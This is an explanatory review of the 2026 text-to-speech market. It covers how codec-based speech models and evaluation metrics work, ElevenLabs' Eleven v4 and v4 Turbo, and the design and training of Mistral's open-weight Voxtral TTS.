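# Eleven v4 and its rivals in the 2026 text-to-speech market

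## How speech models work and how they are compared

Text-to-speech (TTS) is software that turns written text into spoken audio. Audiobook publishers, game studios and companies with automated phone lines use it, and so do people who cannot easily read a screen. ElevenLabs, which released its first voice tools in January 2023, sells TTS as a service. On 28 September 2026 it released two models, Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo. By then the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba had published models that anyone can download, and several other companies were selling strong models.

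Speech synthesis methods have changed twice since the 2000s, according to *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The statistical systems of that decade tended to sound dull. Neural networks replaced them from about 2016 and came close to human quality. Many of the newest systems use techniques from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and predict speech much as those models predict text.

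### From text to sound

A speaker might take 2.4 seconds to say "The last train to Bath leaves at nine". Mistral's report *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes one current design in enough detail to follow that sentence through it from start to finish.

At the quality Mistral uses, each second of audio consists of 24,000 numbers, and the finished sentence has 57,600. Predicting them one at a time would be very slow, so the system works on a compressed form. A component called a speech tokenizer, or codec, cuts audio into frames of 80 milliseconds and stores each frame as 37 whole numbers, called tokens. This reduces the sentence to 30 frames, or 1,110 tokens.

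One token in each frame is semantic and represents what the speaker is saying. The other 36 are acoustic and represent how it sounds, including the speaker's timbre and the room. If a woman in a studio and a man on a station platform both say the sentence about the train, the two recordings should have similar semantic tokens and quite different acoustic ones. *AudioLM* (2022) tested this division by keeping the semantic tokens of real recordings and generating new acoustic tokens. A speech recogniser's transcripts of the new audio stayed close to the originals, even though the background noise could change. The division is a matter of degree, however. Xiang, Wen and colleagues at Alibaba (*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, 2026) trained a tokenizer to encode speaker and emotion in its codes as well.

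A language model takes the text and predicts the semantic token of the first frame from 8,192 possible codes. It adds that frame to its input, predicts the second, and repeats until it produces a code that marks the end of the audio. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, because each step depends on the earlier ones. When the model reaches "nine", its input already includes everything from "The last train" onwards, which helps it give the final word the falling pitch of a finished statement. This slows generation, because the model cannot start frame 30 until it has finished frame 29. An early mistake also becomes part of the input for every later frame.

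For the acoustic tokens Mistral uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into audio features in a small number of computed steps. A second, smaller network estimates a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which each noisy value should move. Suppose one value starts at −0.6 and ought to end at 0.2. The velocity is 0.8, and the rule for each of eight steps is

new value = old value + velocity × 1/8

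so the value moves by 0.1 at a time and arrives on the eighth step. In practice the network estimates the velocity afresh at every step and moves all 36 values together, after which the system rounds each to one of 21 levels. Predicting the 36 tokens one after another would take 36 steps per frame.

Finally, the codec's decoder turns the tokens back into a sound wave. It can decode a few frames at a time, so a listener may hear "The last train" while the model is still generating the tokens for "nine".

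In *Iterate to Differentiate*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort current models into autoregressive models, non-autoregressive models that generate the whole utterance in parallel, and hybrids. According to Xiang and colleagues, purely autoregressive systems stream well but can lose fine detail when they compress sound into discrete codes, while flow matching over a whole utterance keeps the detail but makes streaming harder. Their own model is a hybrid, with a separate vocoder at the end that produces the waveform.

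The same approach lets a model imitate a stranger's voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, which treats a short recording as a prompt, as a chatbot treats the opening of a conversation. Given a recording of "Good morning, this is Anna" followed by the text, the model continues in Anna's voice with the sentence about the train. This is called zero-shot voice cloning because it needs no further training on the new speaker, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that VALL-E needs a three-second recording. Alibaba's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of the technique. One converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, which is fast enough for real-time use. The other gives the model the recording and its transcript, and better preserves the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

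### Scores that a computer can calculate

Word error rate (WER) is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the generated audio. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) gives the usual formula:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the original text

Suppose the recogniser transcribes the example as "The train to bat leaves at about nine". It has dropped "last", swapped "Bath" for "bat" and added "about", making three errors against eight words, a WER of 37.5%. Good models score far lower, often below 2% on English test sentences, and at that level WER becomes less reliable. In the English results that Xiang and colleagues collected, human recordings had a WER of 2.14% and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS had 1.24%. The recogniser probably transcribes tidy synthetic speech more accurately than ordinary human speech, so the lower score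 is weak evidence that Qwen3-TTS speaks more clearly than people do.

WER also weights every word equally, so dropping "the" raises it as much as dropping "Bath", and it does not measure delivery. Xiang and colleagues found that training aggressively to lower the error rate consistently made speech less natural. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. Mistral measured WER with its own recogniser, while many others use OpenAI's Whisper, and Yang and colleagues list studies that drew from 40 to 1,234 test utterances from the same collection.

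Speaker similarity measures how close the generated voice is to the reference recording. A network trained to recognise speakers turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. With lists of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, and identical lists score 1. The score depends heavily on the network used. On a Chinese test, Xiang and colleagues scored the model LongCat-AudioDiT at 0.818 and their own model at 0.792 with one network. With a second network, their own model scored higher, at 0.847 to LongCat-AudioDiT's 0.806. Noise and microphone quality can also shift the score, according to Yang and colleagues, and above a certain level listeners find further gains hard to notice.

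Neither measure covers whether speech sounds natural. Researchers have long measured naturalness by asking listeners to rate clips from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many papers instead report a score predicted by a network trained on past ratings. UTMOS and its successor UTMOSv2 are among the most common of these networks.

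The evidence against relying on predicted scores is strong. Mistral's team found UTMOS "only weakly correlated with human preference" and poorly calibrated across languages. In the same tests, ElevenLabs' fast model, Flash v2.5, beat the company's more expressive Eleven v3 on most automatic measures, but human listeners preferred v3. Shen and colleagues compared 11 downloadable models and found a correlation of just 0.118 between the UTMOSv2 ranking and listeners' ranking for naturalness, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Speaker similarity, a narrower measure, did much better, with a correlation of 0.68 with listeners' judgements of whether the voice matched.

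*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the failure. It tested how often the predictors favored the same clip in a pair as human listeners. On older systems with audible flaws, UTMOSv2 matched the listeners' choice 90% of the time. On four clean commercial systems it matched 52.8% of the time, about as good as always choosing the longer clip. Developers had built most of these predictors to detect damage, such as noise and distortion, and modern synthetic speech has very little of it. The mistakes that remain include wrong sounds, misplaced phrase breaks and wrongly stressed words, such as "record" stressed as a noun where the sentence needs the verb. Listeners notice all of these, but *Beyond Naturalness* (2026) found that none of the predictors it tested reliably caught them.

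### Blind listening tests

A blind test asks people to judge audio without knowing which system produced it. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes the standard forms, in which listeners rate single clips from 1 to 5, compare two clips on a scale from −3 to +3, or rate how alike two voices are. Companies often report a simpler figure, the win rate. If listeners hear 100 pairs, prefer model A in 48, prefer model B in 32 and call 20 a tie, A's win rate without ties is 48 out of 80, or 60%. That figure doesn't show that a fifth of the comparisons were ties. Public arenas collect many votes on pairs of clips and convert them into Elo scores. The gap between two models' scores predicts how often listeners will prefer one over the other.

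Listening tests come closest to measuring what customers care about, but they also have flaws. Yang and colleagues note that ratings bunch near the top of the scale as systems improve, and that an average of 4.3 in one study cannot be compared with 4.1 in another, because different people rated different clips. Most tests also use short utterances, which reveal little about whether a voice stays consistent through an audiobook chapter. Whoever runs the test also chooses the sentences and voices. In Mistral's comparison of stock voices, 66 of the 77 prompts called for a particular emotion, which favours expressive models over plain, steady ones.

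Listeners may also barely agree with one another. For the four commercial systems, Asonitis and colleagues randomly split the fifteen voters on each pair into halves, and the two halves reached the same verdict only 53% of the time. Each system won between 49% and 51% of the votes overall. A small lead among top models therefore means little without a great many votes, and few customers may notice even a real lead.

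### Measures of speed

Time to first audio is the delay between sending text and receiving the first sound. ElevenLabs' *Understanding latency* distinguishes it from model inference latency, the time the model spends computing. Inference latency is always shorter because it leaves out the network and the listener's audio player, and companies tend to advertise it. Either figure can be measured with a short text on an idle server, and a busy service will be slower.

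Real-time factor (RTF) is computing time divided by the length of the audio produced, so a value below 1 means the system generates speech faster than it plays. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) measured Qwen3-TTS at about 20 milliseconds of computing for each 80-millisecond frame on a single graphics card, an RTF of roughly 0.25. At that rate, the example sentence takes 0.6 seconds to compute. RTF does not measure how long the listener waits for the first sound. A system that generates the whole sentence before playing any of it makes the listener wait the full 0.6 seconds, while one that streams can start much sooner with the same RTF. Yang and colleagues add that many papers don't name the hardware, and that some leave the final decoding stage out of the computing time.

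### Closed models and open weights

The terms of access limit which models a buyer can use, whatever their quality and speed. A closed model is available only through its maker's products or under contract. Most developers use one through an API, which lets their program send text to the provider and receive audio. The provider sets the price and can change or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own machines. The licence determines what they may use it for. Mistral released Voxtral TTS under a non-commercial licence, so a university laboratory can study the model freely, but a company that wants to put it in a paid product has to reach an agreement with Mistral or use its paid API. A permissive licence also allows commercial use, usually on light conditions such as keeping a copyright notice. An ElevenLabs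 customer can therefore switch to a permissively licensed model and pay only for the computers that run it. Releasing a model under a non-commercial licence mostly serves to advertise its maker's paid services.

### ElevenLabs before v4

ElevenLabs released Multilingual v2 in 2023, when it ended its beta phase. The model covered 28 languages and kept a speaker's voice and original accent across them. In December 2024, the company announced Flash for voice agents, which are programs that hold spoken conversations with customers (ElevenLabs, 2024). Flash v2 handled only English, while Flash v2.5 handled 32 languages. *Meet Flash* reports a generation time of 75 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and slightly lower quality and emotional depth than the company's slower Turbo models.

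Eleven v3 opened as a public alpha in June 2025. It supported more than 70 languages, dialogue between several speakers, and text tags for effects such as a whisper, a laugh or an angry tone. ElevenLabs' *What is Eleven v3 (Alpha)?* barred commercial use of the output. The model became generally available in February 2026, according to Signal Lens' *Eleven v3* (2026). Reeve's *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* reports that in company tests, users preferred the new version to the alpha 72% of the time, and errors in reading numbers and symbols fell from 15.3% to 4.9%. The alpha had sometimes read the digits of a phone number as a single number in the millions.

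Even after the general release, ElevenLabs' *What is Eleven v3?* called the model unsuitable for live conversation because it was slow and its output varied more from one attempt to the next. It was slow because it used a larger network and a higher-fidelity codec than Flash, so each second of speech took more computing. Variation is a bigger problem on a phone call, where the customer hears the first take, than in audiobook production, where a producer can discard a bad take and generate another.

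ElevenLabs partly closed the gap in February 2026 with Eleven v3 Conversational, a version tuned for real-time dialogue. *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* presented it as part of the company's product for building voice agents. Until v4 arrived, ElevenLabs' *How to choose the right model* still recommended v3 for quality and Flash for low latency. The company's documentation described this trade-off as permanent, explaining that v3's quality came from extra computation and so could not be achieved at Flash's speed.

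## Eleven v4 and Eleven v4 Turbo

ElevenLabs first demonstrated v4 publicly in June 2026, at a company summit in Warsaw's Teatr Wielki. Synthetic voices held a conversation about the city, with changes of accent, whispering and some singing, according to XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human*. Mati Staniszewski, who founded the company with Piotr Dabkowski, told the audience that "if your AI sounds robotic, there will be no trust in it". The finished model went on sale on 28 September, with a faster variant, v4 Turbo. In *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) emphasise acting most, meaning speech that suits the meaning of the text in a voice that still sounds like the same person.

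### How the two models divide the work

Eleven v4 is for recordings made for publication, such as audiobooks, game dialogue and adverts. According to ElevenLabs' *Models*, it accepts up to 10,000 characters per request, which is twice v3's limit and enough for about ten minutes of audio. A ten-hour audiobook therefore takes about 60 requests instead of 120, with fewer joins where the voice might change.

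Eleven v4 Turbo is for live conversation, including support calls, assistants and game characters that answer the player. It receives text over a websocket, a connection that stays open while a program sends and receives data, so a voice agent doesn't have to open a new connection for every reply. (ElevenLabs has reused a name here. Its earlier Turbo v2 and v2.5 are older models that it now advises customers to replace with Flash.)

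Eleven v3 Conversational had already brought expressive speech to live calls, but its median computing delay was about 165 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for Flash v2.5. ElevenLabs lists v4 Turbo at about 100 milliseconds too. If Turbo's speech is nearly as good as v4's, customers no longer give up much speed for expression, and the main remaining reason to choose Flash is its lower price.

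Staniszewski and Dabkowski add that their engineers tuned Turbo and ElevenAgents, the company's product for building voice agents, as a single system. This may well make calls run more smoothly, but customers who connect Turbo to another company's agent software may not get the same results, and customers who want to leave must replace more than a speech model.

### Directing a performance in writing

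The launch post opens with the line "I need you to stay calm". A doctor might say it gently to a frightened patient, and a game character might shout it to a squad before a battle. The words alone don't determine the pitch, pace and loudness, so the model has to get them from elsewhere, such as the rest of the script. If the preceding lines describe a hospital ward, v4 should produce the gentle version without any instruction.

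A TTS model reads aloud any context added to guide its delivery. A writer who wants a sad line can add "she said, her voice trembling with sadness", but someone then has to cut those words from the recording. ElevenLabs' *Best practices* still describes this method. Audio tags avoid the problem because they are instructions in square brackets that affect the sound but that the model does not read out. In one launch sample, "[excited, happy]" precedes a restaurant's announcement that its mango sticky rice is back on the menu. In another, "[sleepy drowsy voice]" precedes a plea for five more minutes in bed.

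Users can write tags in ordinary language, such as "[said angrily in French accent]". Tags can also add sounds, such as a laugh with "[laughs]" or background rain with "[light rain]". Capital letters add emphasis, and an ellipsis adds a pause. The "Enhance" button on ElevenLabs' website marks up a script automatically by passing it to a language model. The model's instructions allow it to insert tags, capitals and punctuation, but forbid it to change any words or add music or sound effects.

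Very little of this is new in kind. Eleven v3 already had tags, and ElevenLabs gives the same prompting advice for both models. Staniszewski and Dabkowski claim that v4 follows tags more accurately than earlier models, but they give no error rate, so customers who want to know how often it misses a tag have to test it themselves. By contrast, when v3 left its alpha phase, ElevenLabs gave before-and-after figures for errors in reading numbers and symbols.

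According to the documentation, v4 occasionally confuses voice directions with sound effects because the same brackets control both. A tag such as "[thunderous]" before a general's speech could plausibly produce thunder. ElevenLabs recommends wording that can only describe a voice, such as "[low, gravelly voice]".

Results also depend on the voice. Each voice comes from recordings of a person, and v4 reproduces a whisper more easily if those recordings include whispering. ElevenLabs gives inconsistent guidance about voices whose recordings don't. It writes that such a voice should still be able to follow the tag, perhaps less reliably, but further down the same page it advises that "a hyped voice won't whisper convincingly". A studio casting a voice for a whole series would be wise to assume the second statement is right until its own tests show otherwise.

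Singing and strong accents, both featured in the Warsaw demonstration, are listed in the documentation under experimental tags, with a warning that they may be less consistent across voices. The demonstration wasn't misleading, since Staniszewski said there that the quality would keep improving. But customers can't judge a model's usual performance from prepared samples, which show it at its best.

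### Pauses and pronunciation

Many speech systems accept SSML, a markup language in which a writer can request a pause of exactly 1.5 seconds, for example. Neither v3 nor v4 supports these older pause commands. A writer can use an ellipsis or a tag such as "[long pause]" instead, but the model determines how long the pause lasts. This hardly matters for a novel, but a meditation app, or a language course that gives learners three seconds to answer, would need separate software to insert the silence.

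Control over pronunciation, by contrast, has become more exact. Names and technical terms cause trouble for any TTS model, and v4 lets a writer spell them in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), in which each symbol stands for one sound. The writer puts the spelling between slashes within an ordinary sentence. "Phonetics" becomes /fəˈnɛtɪks/, where the raised mark shows that the next syllable is stressed. Among ElevenLabs' older models, only Flash v2 accepted phonetic spellings, and it needed a longer, XML-style tag around each word.

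The method relies on the user to type the correct symbols. A sample sentence in ElevenLabs' documentation puts the main stress on the last syllable of both "glucose" and "insulin", although English speakers stress the first. A model that followed those spellings would mispronounce both words. ElevenLabs tells users to check their transcriptions against a dictionary.

Even a correct spelling doesn't guarantee the right pronunciation, because results can vary by voice and phrase. ElevenLabs advises customers who need consistency to generate the audio more than once and choose the best version. An audiobook producer can do that, but a pharmacy's phone line can't because it generates speech during the call. The pharmacy could record the names of common drugs in advance, but it would lose part of the benefit of live speech.

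### Dialogue as one scene

With v4, a writer submits a whole exchange with a voice assigned to each speaker, and the model can take one character's line into account when it produces the reply. Staniszewski and Dabkowski contrast this with "stitching together isolated lines". If a program generates the lines separately, a character who answers "No" to "Did you find it?" sounds much the same whether the question was idle or panicked, because the model never receives the question. The sample scripts in the documentation include interruptions, in which one speaker finishes the other's sentence.

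Eleven v3 could also generate dialogue between several speakers, so this is again an improvement to an existing feature. It should matter most in drama and games. A narrated textbook has only one speaker, so it doesn't benefit. In a support call, the software voices only one side, so the benefit depends on how much of the caller's speech the agent passes to the speech model as context.

### Cloned voices in other languages

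According to Webrazzi's *ElevenLabs, 90'dan fazla dili destekleyen Eleven v4 ve v4 Turbo'yu tanıttı* (2026), v4 can clone a voice from a ten-second recording. VALL-E needed only three seconds in 2023, so the short sample is not an advance in itself. Existing customers gain more from v4's support for Professional Voice Clones, which ElevenLabs makes from much longer recordings. The company had not fully optimised these clones for v3 and warns that they can sound worse on it than on earlier models. Customers who had paid for a professional clone therefore had a good reason to skip v3 that does not apply to v4.

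The more ambitious feature concerns accents. If an English speaker named Anna records a sample in English and v4 uses her voice to read a Spanish text, the result should still sound like Anna, but with the accent of a native Spanish speaker. ElevenLabs had the opposite aim in 2023, when it presented Multilingual v2 as a model that kept a speaker's original accent in every language. A company that dubs a training video probably wants a native Spanish accent, while the makers of a film about an Englishwoman in Madrid might want to keep her English one.

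Anna's ten-second recording contains both her timbre and her English vowels, and the model has to carry over the timbre without the accent for the whole passage. In a model that builds speech step by step, one slightly English vowel becomes part of the input for everything that follows, which may be why cloned voices have tended to slide back towards their first accent in longer passages. Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 no longer does this. The usual automatic scores are a poor check on the claim, since a speech recogniser can give accented Spanish a word error rate of zero. Native listeners need to judge passages several minutes long.

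ElevenLabs's documentation lists 91 languages for v4 and 85 for v3, a smaller gain than the advertised "90+" and "70+" suggest. The v4 list adds nine languages, among them Amharic, Lao, Zulu and Wolof, and omits three that v3 has: Irish, Yoruba and Chichewa. ElevenLabs introduces both lists with the word "including", so they may be incomplete, but broadcasters who need one of the omitted languages should check that v4 supports it before switching. A listing also doesn't guarantee quality. Spanish and Kamba, a language of Kenya, are both listed, though far more recorded Spanish exists to train on.

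### What ElevenLabs has disclosed about the design

Staniszewski and Dabkowski describe v4 as "built on an entirely new architecture" and write that Turbo uses the same technology. They attribute the steadiness of v4's voices to a new method for capturing speakers' identities. The passage headed "A new architecture built for performance" describes results such as cleaner audio and better control, but not the components that produce them. The v4 entry in ElevenLabs' model documentation lists uses, languages and limits, but gives no parameter count or description of the training data.

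Mistral disclosed far more about Voxtral TTS than ElevenLabs did about v4. The "new architecture" in v4 could mean a different codec, a different way of predicting the tokens, or a design that uses neither a codec nor token prediction. Turbo's speed narrows the possibilities only a little, because a smaller network, fewer steps per frame, or a codec that needs fewer tokens per second of speech would each shorten the delay.

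It is just as hard to tell how the new method for speaker identity works. Alibaba clones voices in two ways, using either a fixed list of numbers or the recording itself. The list should help keep a voice consistent, while the recording carries more of the speaker's rhythm and probably more of the accent. ElevenLabs in effect claims the advantages of both for v4, saying that a voice keeps its character and stays stable while the accent changes. Separating timbre from accent before generation would explain all of this, but so would extensive training on bilingual speakers.

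Most customers don't need the missing detail, since they can judge the audio by ear. It matters more for judging how v4 will compete with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one of those can count its parameters, time it on their own hardware and estimate what each hour of speech costs to produce. Outsiders can't make that estimate for v4 without knowing its size, so it is hard to tell how far ElevenLabs could cut its prices if a free rival came close in quality, or how long the rival's developers would need to catch up.

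### ElevenLabs' own preference tests

The main evidence that ElevenLabs offers for v4's quality is a set of blind tests in which about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models. A chart in the launch post breaks the result down by opponent, with v4 winning between 65% and 81% of the comparisons. (Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, also ranked v4 first.)

Those margins are large compared with the results of Asonitis and colleagues' test, in which listeners had almost no preference among four commercial systems. Either the model that wins three comparisons in four is a clear improvement, or the test suits it, and quite possibly both are true.

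The percentages become easier to compare with public rankings after conversion to Elo points. On the standard scale, if listeners prefer a model in a share p of comparisons, its lead is

lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Winning 65% of comparisons corresponds to an Elo lead of about 108 points, 75% to 191 and 81% to 252. If a public arena shows v4 ahead of the same opponents by only 20 or 30 points, the two tests disagree, and the sentences or voices in one of them probably favoured a particular model.

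A small number of votes would be the least serious problem. With only 100 votes against the toughest opponent, a result of 65% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so it would still be above half. Votes on only a handful of sentences would justify less confidence, since a model may happen to read one of them badly. Ties could matter more than the number of votes. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and ElevenLabs left them out, its 75% would mean that listeners chose v4 in only 60% of all comparisons.

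The choice of sentences probably has the largest effect. ElevenLabs named the image file for its chart "Expressiveness-chart", which suggests that the test concentrated on expressive speech. That would be reasonable for a model made for emotional range, and Mistral also weighted its comparison towards emotional prompts. But a bank that wants account balances read out clearly would learn little from it. Listeners who enjoy v4's sleepy mumble in a ten-second clip might also find such expressive delivery tiring in an hour-long reading of contract law.

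The choice of opponents matters most when comparing v4 with open-weight models. A high average win rate can come from weak opponents, and beating other paid services doesn't show how v4 would do against Voxtral TTS or Qwen3-TTS. The lowest win rate is more informative than the average. Even in ElevenLabs' own test, listeners preferred the strongest opponent to v4 in about 35% of comparisons.

Fish Audio (2026), which sells rival speech models, published the method of its blind test, making the results easier to assess. The test ran inside the company's production software for ten days from 26 March. Users of the software receive two versions of each audio clip and choose between them. During the test, each version had an independent 10% chance of coming from a competitor, with the same text and reference voice. Only pairs with exactly one competitor version compared Fish Audio with another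 company, and the probability of such a pair was 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

Customers supplied the texts, so the company could not pick sentences that suited its model. The design is still biased, because the voters had already chosen Fish Audio and may like how it sounds. Outsiders can identify this bias and allow for it only because the company described the set-up.

### Consistency from one take to the next

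Preference tests usually compare one clip with another, so they don't measure how often a model produces a bad clip, which was the most common complaint about v3. Artlist's *Introducing Eleven v3 AI voiceover text to speech* warns that results "can vary widely between generations" and that users often need several attempts. It calls v3 less suitable for long or high-volume work. The warning is more credible because Artlist offers v3 to video makers and had a commercial interest in recommending it.

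If only half of v4's takes were usable, a producer would need two takes per line on average, and the audio would cost up to twice the listed price. Raising the usable share to 90% would cut the average to 1.1 takes and nearly eliminate the problem. On a phone call, an agent that speaks 20 sentences, each with a 90% chance of coming out well, has only a 12% chance of finishing without a bad one. At 99% per sentence, that chance rises to 82%. Turbo therefore needs to be much more reliable than v4, even though it has less time to compute each sentence.

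Staniszewski and Dabkowski write that v4 keeps speech consistent through agent conversations, audiobooks and adverts. Customers can test this fairly cheaply by generating the same page twenty times and counting the takes they would reject. The independent benchmark tts-bench compares 26 paid APIs, including ElevenLabs', on identical prompts and publishes the clips, prices and delays. It also tests 99 downloadable models but ranks them separately, so its rankings don't show whether an open model can replace a paid one. Its featured clips are of limited use for judging consistency because there is only one per model.

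ElevenLabs' own catalogue is the clearest sign that v4 has not fully replaced the company's older models for long-form speech. In late November, two months after v4's launch, the company recommended both v4 and its 2023 model, Multilingual v2, for audiobooks. It still described the older model as its "most stable on long-form generations".

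## Voxtral TTS, Mistral's open-weight model

Mistral released Voxtral TTS, its first speech generator, on 26 March 2026, six months before Eleven v4. Earlier Voxtral models, which date from July 2025, transcribed speech or answered questions about recordings, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* (2026). Voxtral TTS speaks English, French, German, Spanish, Dutch, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic. Mistral published the model's design, its own test results and a set of weights, but the weights lack a component that Mistral's best results depend on.

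### How the codec compresses speech

Voxtral's codec has an encoder, which turns recorded sound into tokens, and a decoder, which turns tokens back into sound. The encoder cuts a recording into pieces of 240 samples, or 100 pieces a second, and then halves that rate three times to reach 12.5 frames a second. Each frame is a list of 292 numbers. The codec replaces 256 of them with a single semantic token by finding the closest of 8,192 entries in a learned table. It turns each of the other 36 into an acoustic token by squeezing it into a fixed range and rounding it to one of 21 evenly spaced levels.

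A choice among 8,192 values takes log₂ 8192 = 13 bits, and a choice among 21 takes log₂ 21, or about 4.39 bits. The bitrate is therefore

12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) = 12.5 × (13 + 158.1) ≈ 2,139 bits per second

or about 2.14 kbit/s. Uncompressed audio at the same sampling rate, with the usual 16 bits per sample, needs 384 kbit/s, about 180 times as much. The 2.4-second sentence about the train to Bath shrinks from 115,200 bytes to about 640. Only 13 of the 171 bits in each frame, or 8%, belong to the semantic token. The language model chooses that token itself and leaves the other 92% to a much smaller network.

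Mistral used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to train the codec on what the semantic token should contain. An unchanged copy of Whisper transcribed the training audio, and training penalised the codec whenever its semantic codes differed in direction from Whisper's internal representation of the same stretch of text. The penalty is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so it is zero for a perfect match. Whisper's attention weights also show which moment of the recording matches each piece of text, so Mistral needed neither human transcripts nor a separate alignment program.

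Earlier codecs copied networks that had learned from sound without transcripts, and *Voxtral TTS* describes their "semantic" tokens as more phonetic than semantic. The same may be true of Mistral's own tokens, since an outside analysis summarised by daily.dev found that they do not encode the meaning of words. This is unsurprising, because a frame lasts 80 milliseconds and a word such as "leaves" spans several frames. The text already supplies the meaning, so at this stage the system only needs tokens that determine which sounds to make.

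The rest of the codec's training concerned sound quality. At first Mistral rewarded the codec for reproducing each recording exactly, but multiplied the weight of that reward by 0.9999 at every step. The weight fell to 0.37 after 10,000 steps and was below 0.01 after 50,000. By then the codec was trained mainly against a second network that was learning to tell restored audio from real audio. A codec this small can't reproduce a recording exactly, and training it to do so tends to produce dull, averaged sound.

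Mistral tested its codec against Mimi, the codec in the speech model Moshi, by compressing and restoring the same recordings. At almost the same bitrate, Voxtral's codec did better on every automatic measure, though by small margins on some. Its speaker similarity, for example, was 0.843, compared with 0.829 for Mimi. At its full 4.4 kbit/s, Mimi preserved voices better, scoring 0.902. Voxtral's compression therefore loses some of a speaker's identity, even if the rest of the system makes no errors.

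### The backbone and the voice prompt

The largest component, which Mistral calls the decoder backbone, is a transformer with 3.4 billion parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The backbone began as Ministral 3B, one of the company's small text models, so it had already learned some language before it was trained on audio.

The model takes the reference recording, as tokens, followed by the text to read. For each frame of audio, it looks up a vector for each of the 37 tokens and adds the vectors together, so a frame takes up one position in the input. A ten-second reference therefore takes 125 positions instead of 4,625. Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026) gives two minutes, or 1,500 positions, as the longest passage the model generates in one go.

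Each training example contained a voice recording, a second recording that the model had to predict, and the second recording's transcript. Mistral generated the transcripts with its own speech recogniser, Voxtral Mini Transcribe, and had a language model rewrite some of them so that Voxtral TTS would train on both "5 - 4" and "five minus four". It also froze the part of the network that represents written text, so that training would not degrade the representations of words that are rare in the transcripts. Mistral gave silent frames less weight in training and very long silences no weight, because a model can score well on silence without learning to speak.

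Voxtral TTS has no equivalent of ElevenLabs' audio tags. Because of how it was trained, it copies the delivery of the reference recording along with the timbre, a feature that Mistral's *Text to Speech* calls "voice-as-an-instruction". A producer who wants an angry line has to supply an angry recording of the same speaker. This gives an actor precise control but is awkward for a novel whose narrator changes mood every few lines.

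Voxtral TTS also carries a speaker's accent into other languages. Given a French recording and an English text, it produces French-accented English, according to Mistral's *Speech Generation*, although Mistral did not train it specifically to do this. ElevenLabs, by contrast, designed v4 to give a cloned voice the native accent of each new language.

### Flow matching and guidance

For each frame, the backbone summarizes the text, the voice and the speech so far in a vector *h*. A flow-matching network with 390 million parameters uses *h* to generate the frame's 36 acoustic values. The network was trained to predict a velocity for each value, defined as the difference between the real acoustic value and the random value from which generation starts.

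Mistral then exaggerates the effect of *h*, with a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training it hid *h* from the network 10% of the time, so the network can also estimate a velocity without knowing the text or the voice. In use, it makes both estimates at each step and combines them:

v = α × v(x, t, h) + (1 − α) × v(x, t, ∅)

Here x is the current set of values, t is how far the process has got, ∅ marks the estimate made without *h*, and α is 1.2. If the estimate is 0.8 with *h* and 0.5 without it, the result is 1.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. The formula increases *h*'s contribution, which is 0.3 here, by a fifth.

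A larger α improved almost every automatic score, but Mistral's internal listeners found that high values made the speech follow the reference recording too closely and miss emotion implied by the text. With a calm reference, "This is the best day of my life!" would come out calm. Mistral therefore chose 1.2, but noted that recordings made outside a studio might benefit from a higher value.

*Voxtral TTS* gives the number of steps as eight, while the launch announcement gives 16 "function evaluations". The two figures probably count different things. Guidance requires two estimates per step, so eight steps involve 16 runs of the network. Mistral's paid service may instead have used 16 steps, but Mistral would have had little reason to do this. In its tests, quality rose markedly between two steps and eight, while going beyond eight improved speaker similarity only marginally and slightly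 increased word errors.

Mistral also built two versions without flow matching. One predicted the 36 acoustic tokens in sequence, and the other filled them in over several rounds, as the image generator MaskGIT does. Both worked reasonably well, but listeners preferred flow matching, especially for expressiveness, and it also took less compute to run.

### Preference training

After the main training, Mistral refined the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse. DPO makes the better output more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the pre-DPO model.

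DPO normally compares probabilities, and the semantic tokens have those. The flow-matching network gives only velocities, so Mistral compared its errors instead. Let Δ be the squared velocity error on the better clip minus the error on the worse one, and Δ_ref the same difference for the frozen copy. The loss to minimise is

loss = −log σ(−β × (Δ − Δ_ref))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β, which Mistral set to 0.5, controls how strongly the model responds. At the start the two models are identical, Δ equals Δ_ref, and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the frozen copy has an error of 1.0 on both clips, and training moves the model's errors to 0.9 on the better clip and 1.1 on the worse. Δ is then −0.2 and the loss falls to 0.644.

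A Mistral language model wrote varied texts, the speech model read each several times, and Mistral used automatic measures, not human listeners, to pick the better and worse clips. The measures included word error rate, speaker similarity, steadiness of volume, judgments from language models, and UTMOSv2, a quality predictor that Mistral itself found to be a poor guide to what listeners like, so the "preference" in the name is mostly a preference for good scores. Mistral stopped after one pass through the data because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic.

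Word error rate fell in eight of the nine languages, including from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French. Mistral also noticed that the model skipped and invented fewer words, and that the voice was less likely to fade during a clip. Speaker similarity hardly changed.

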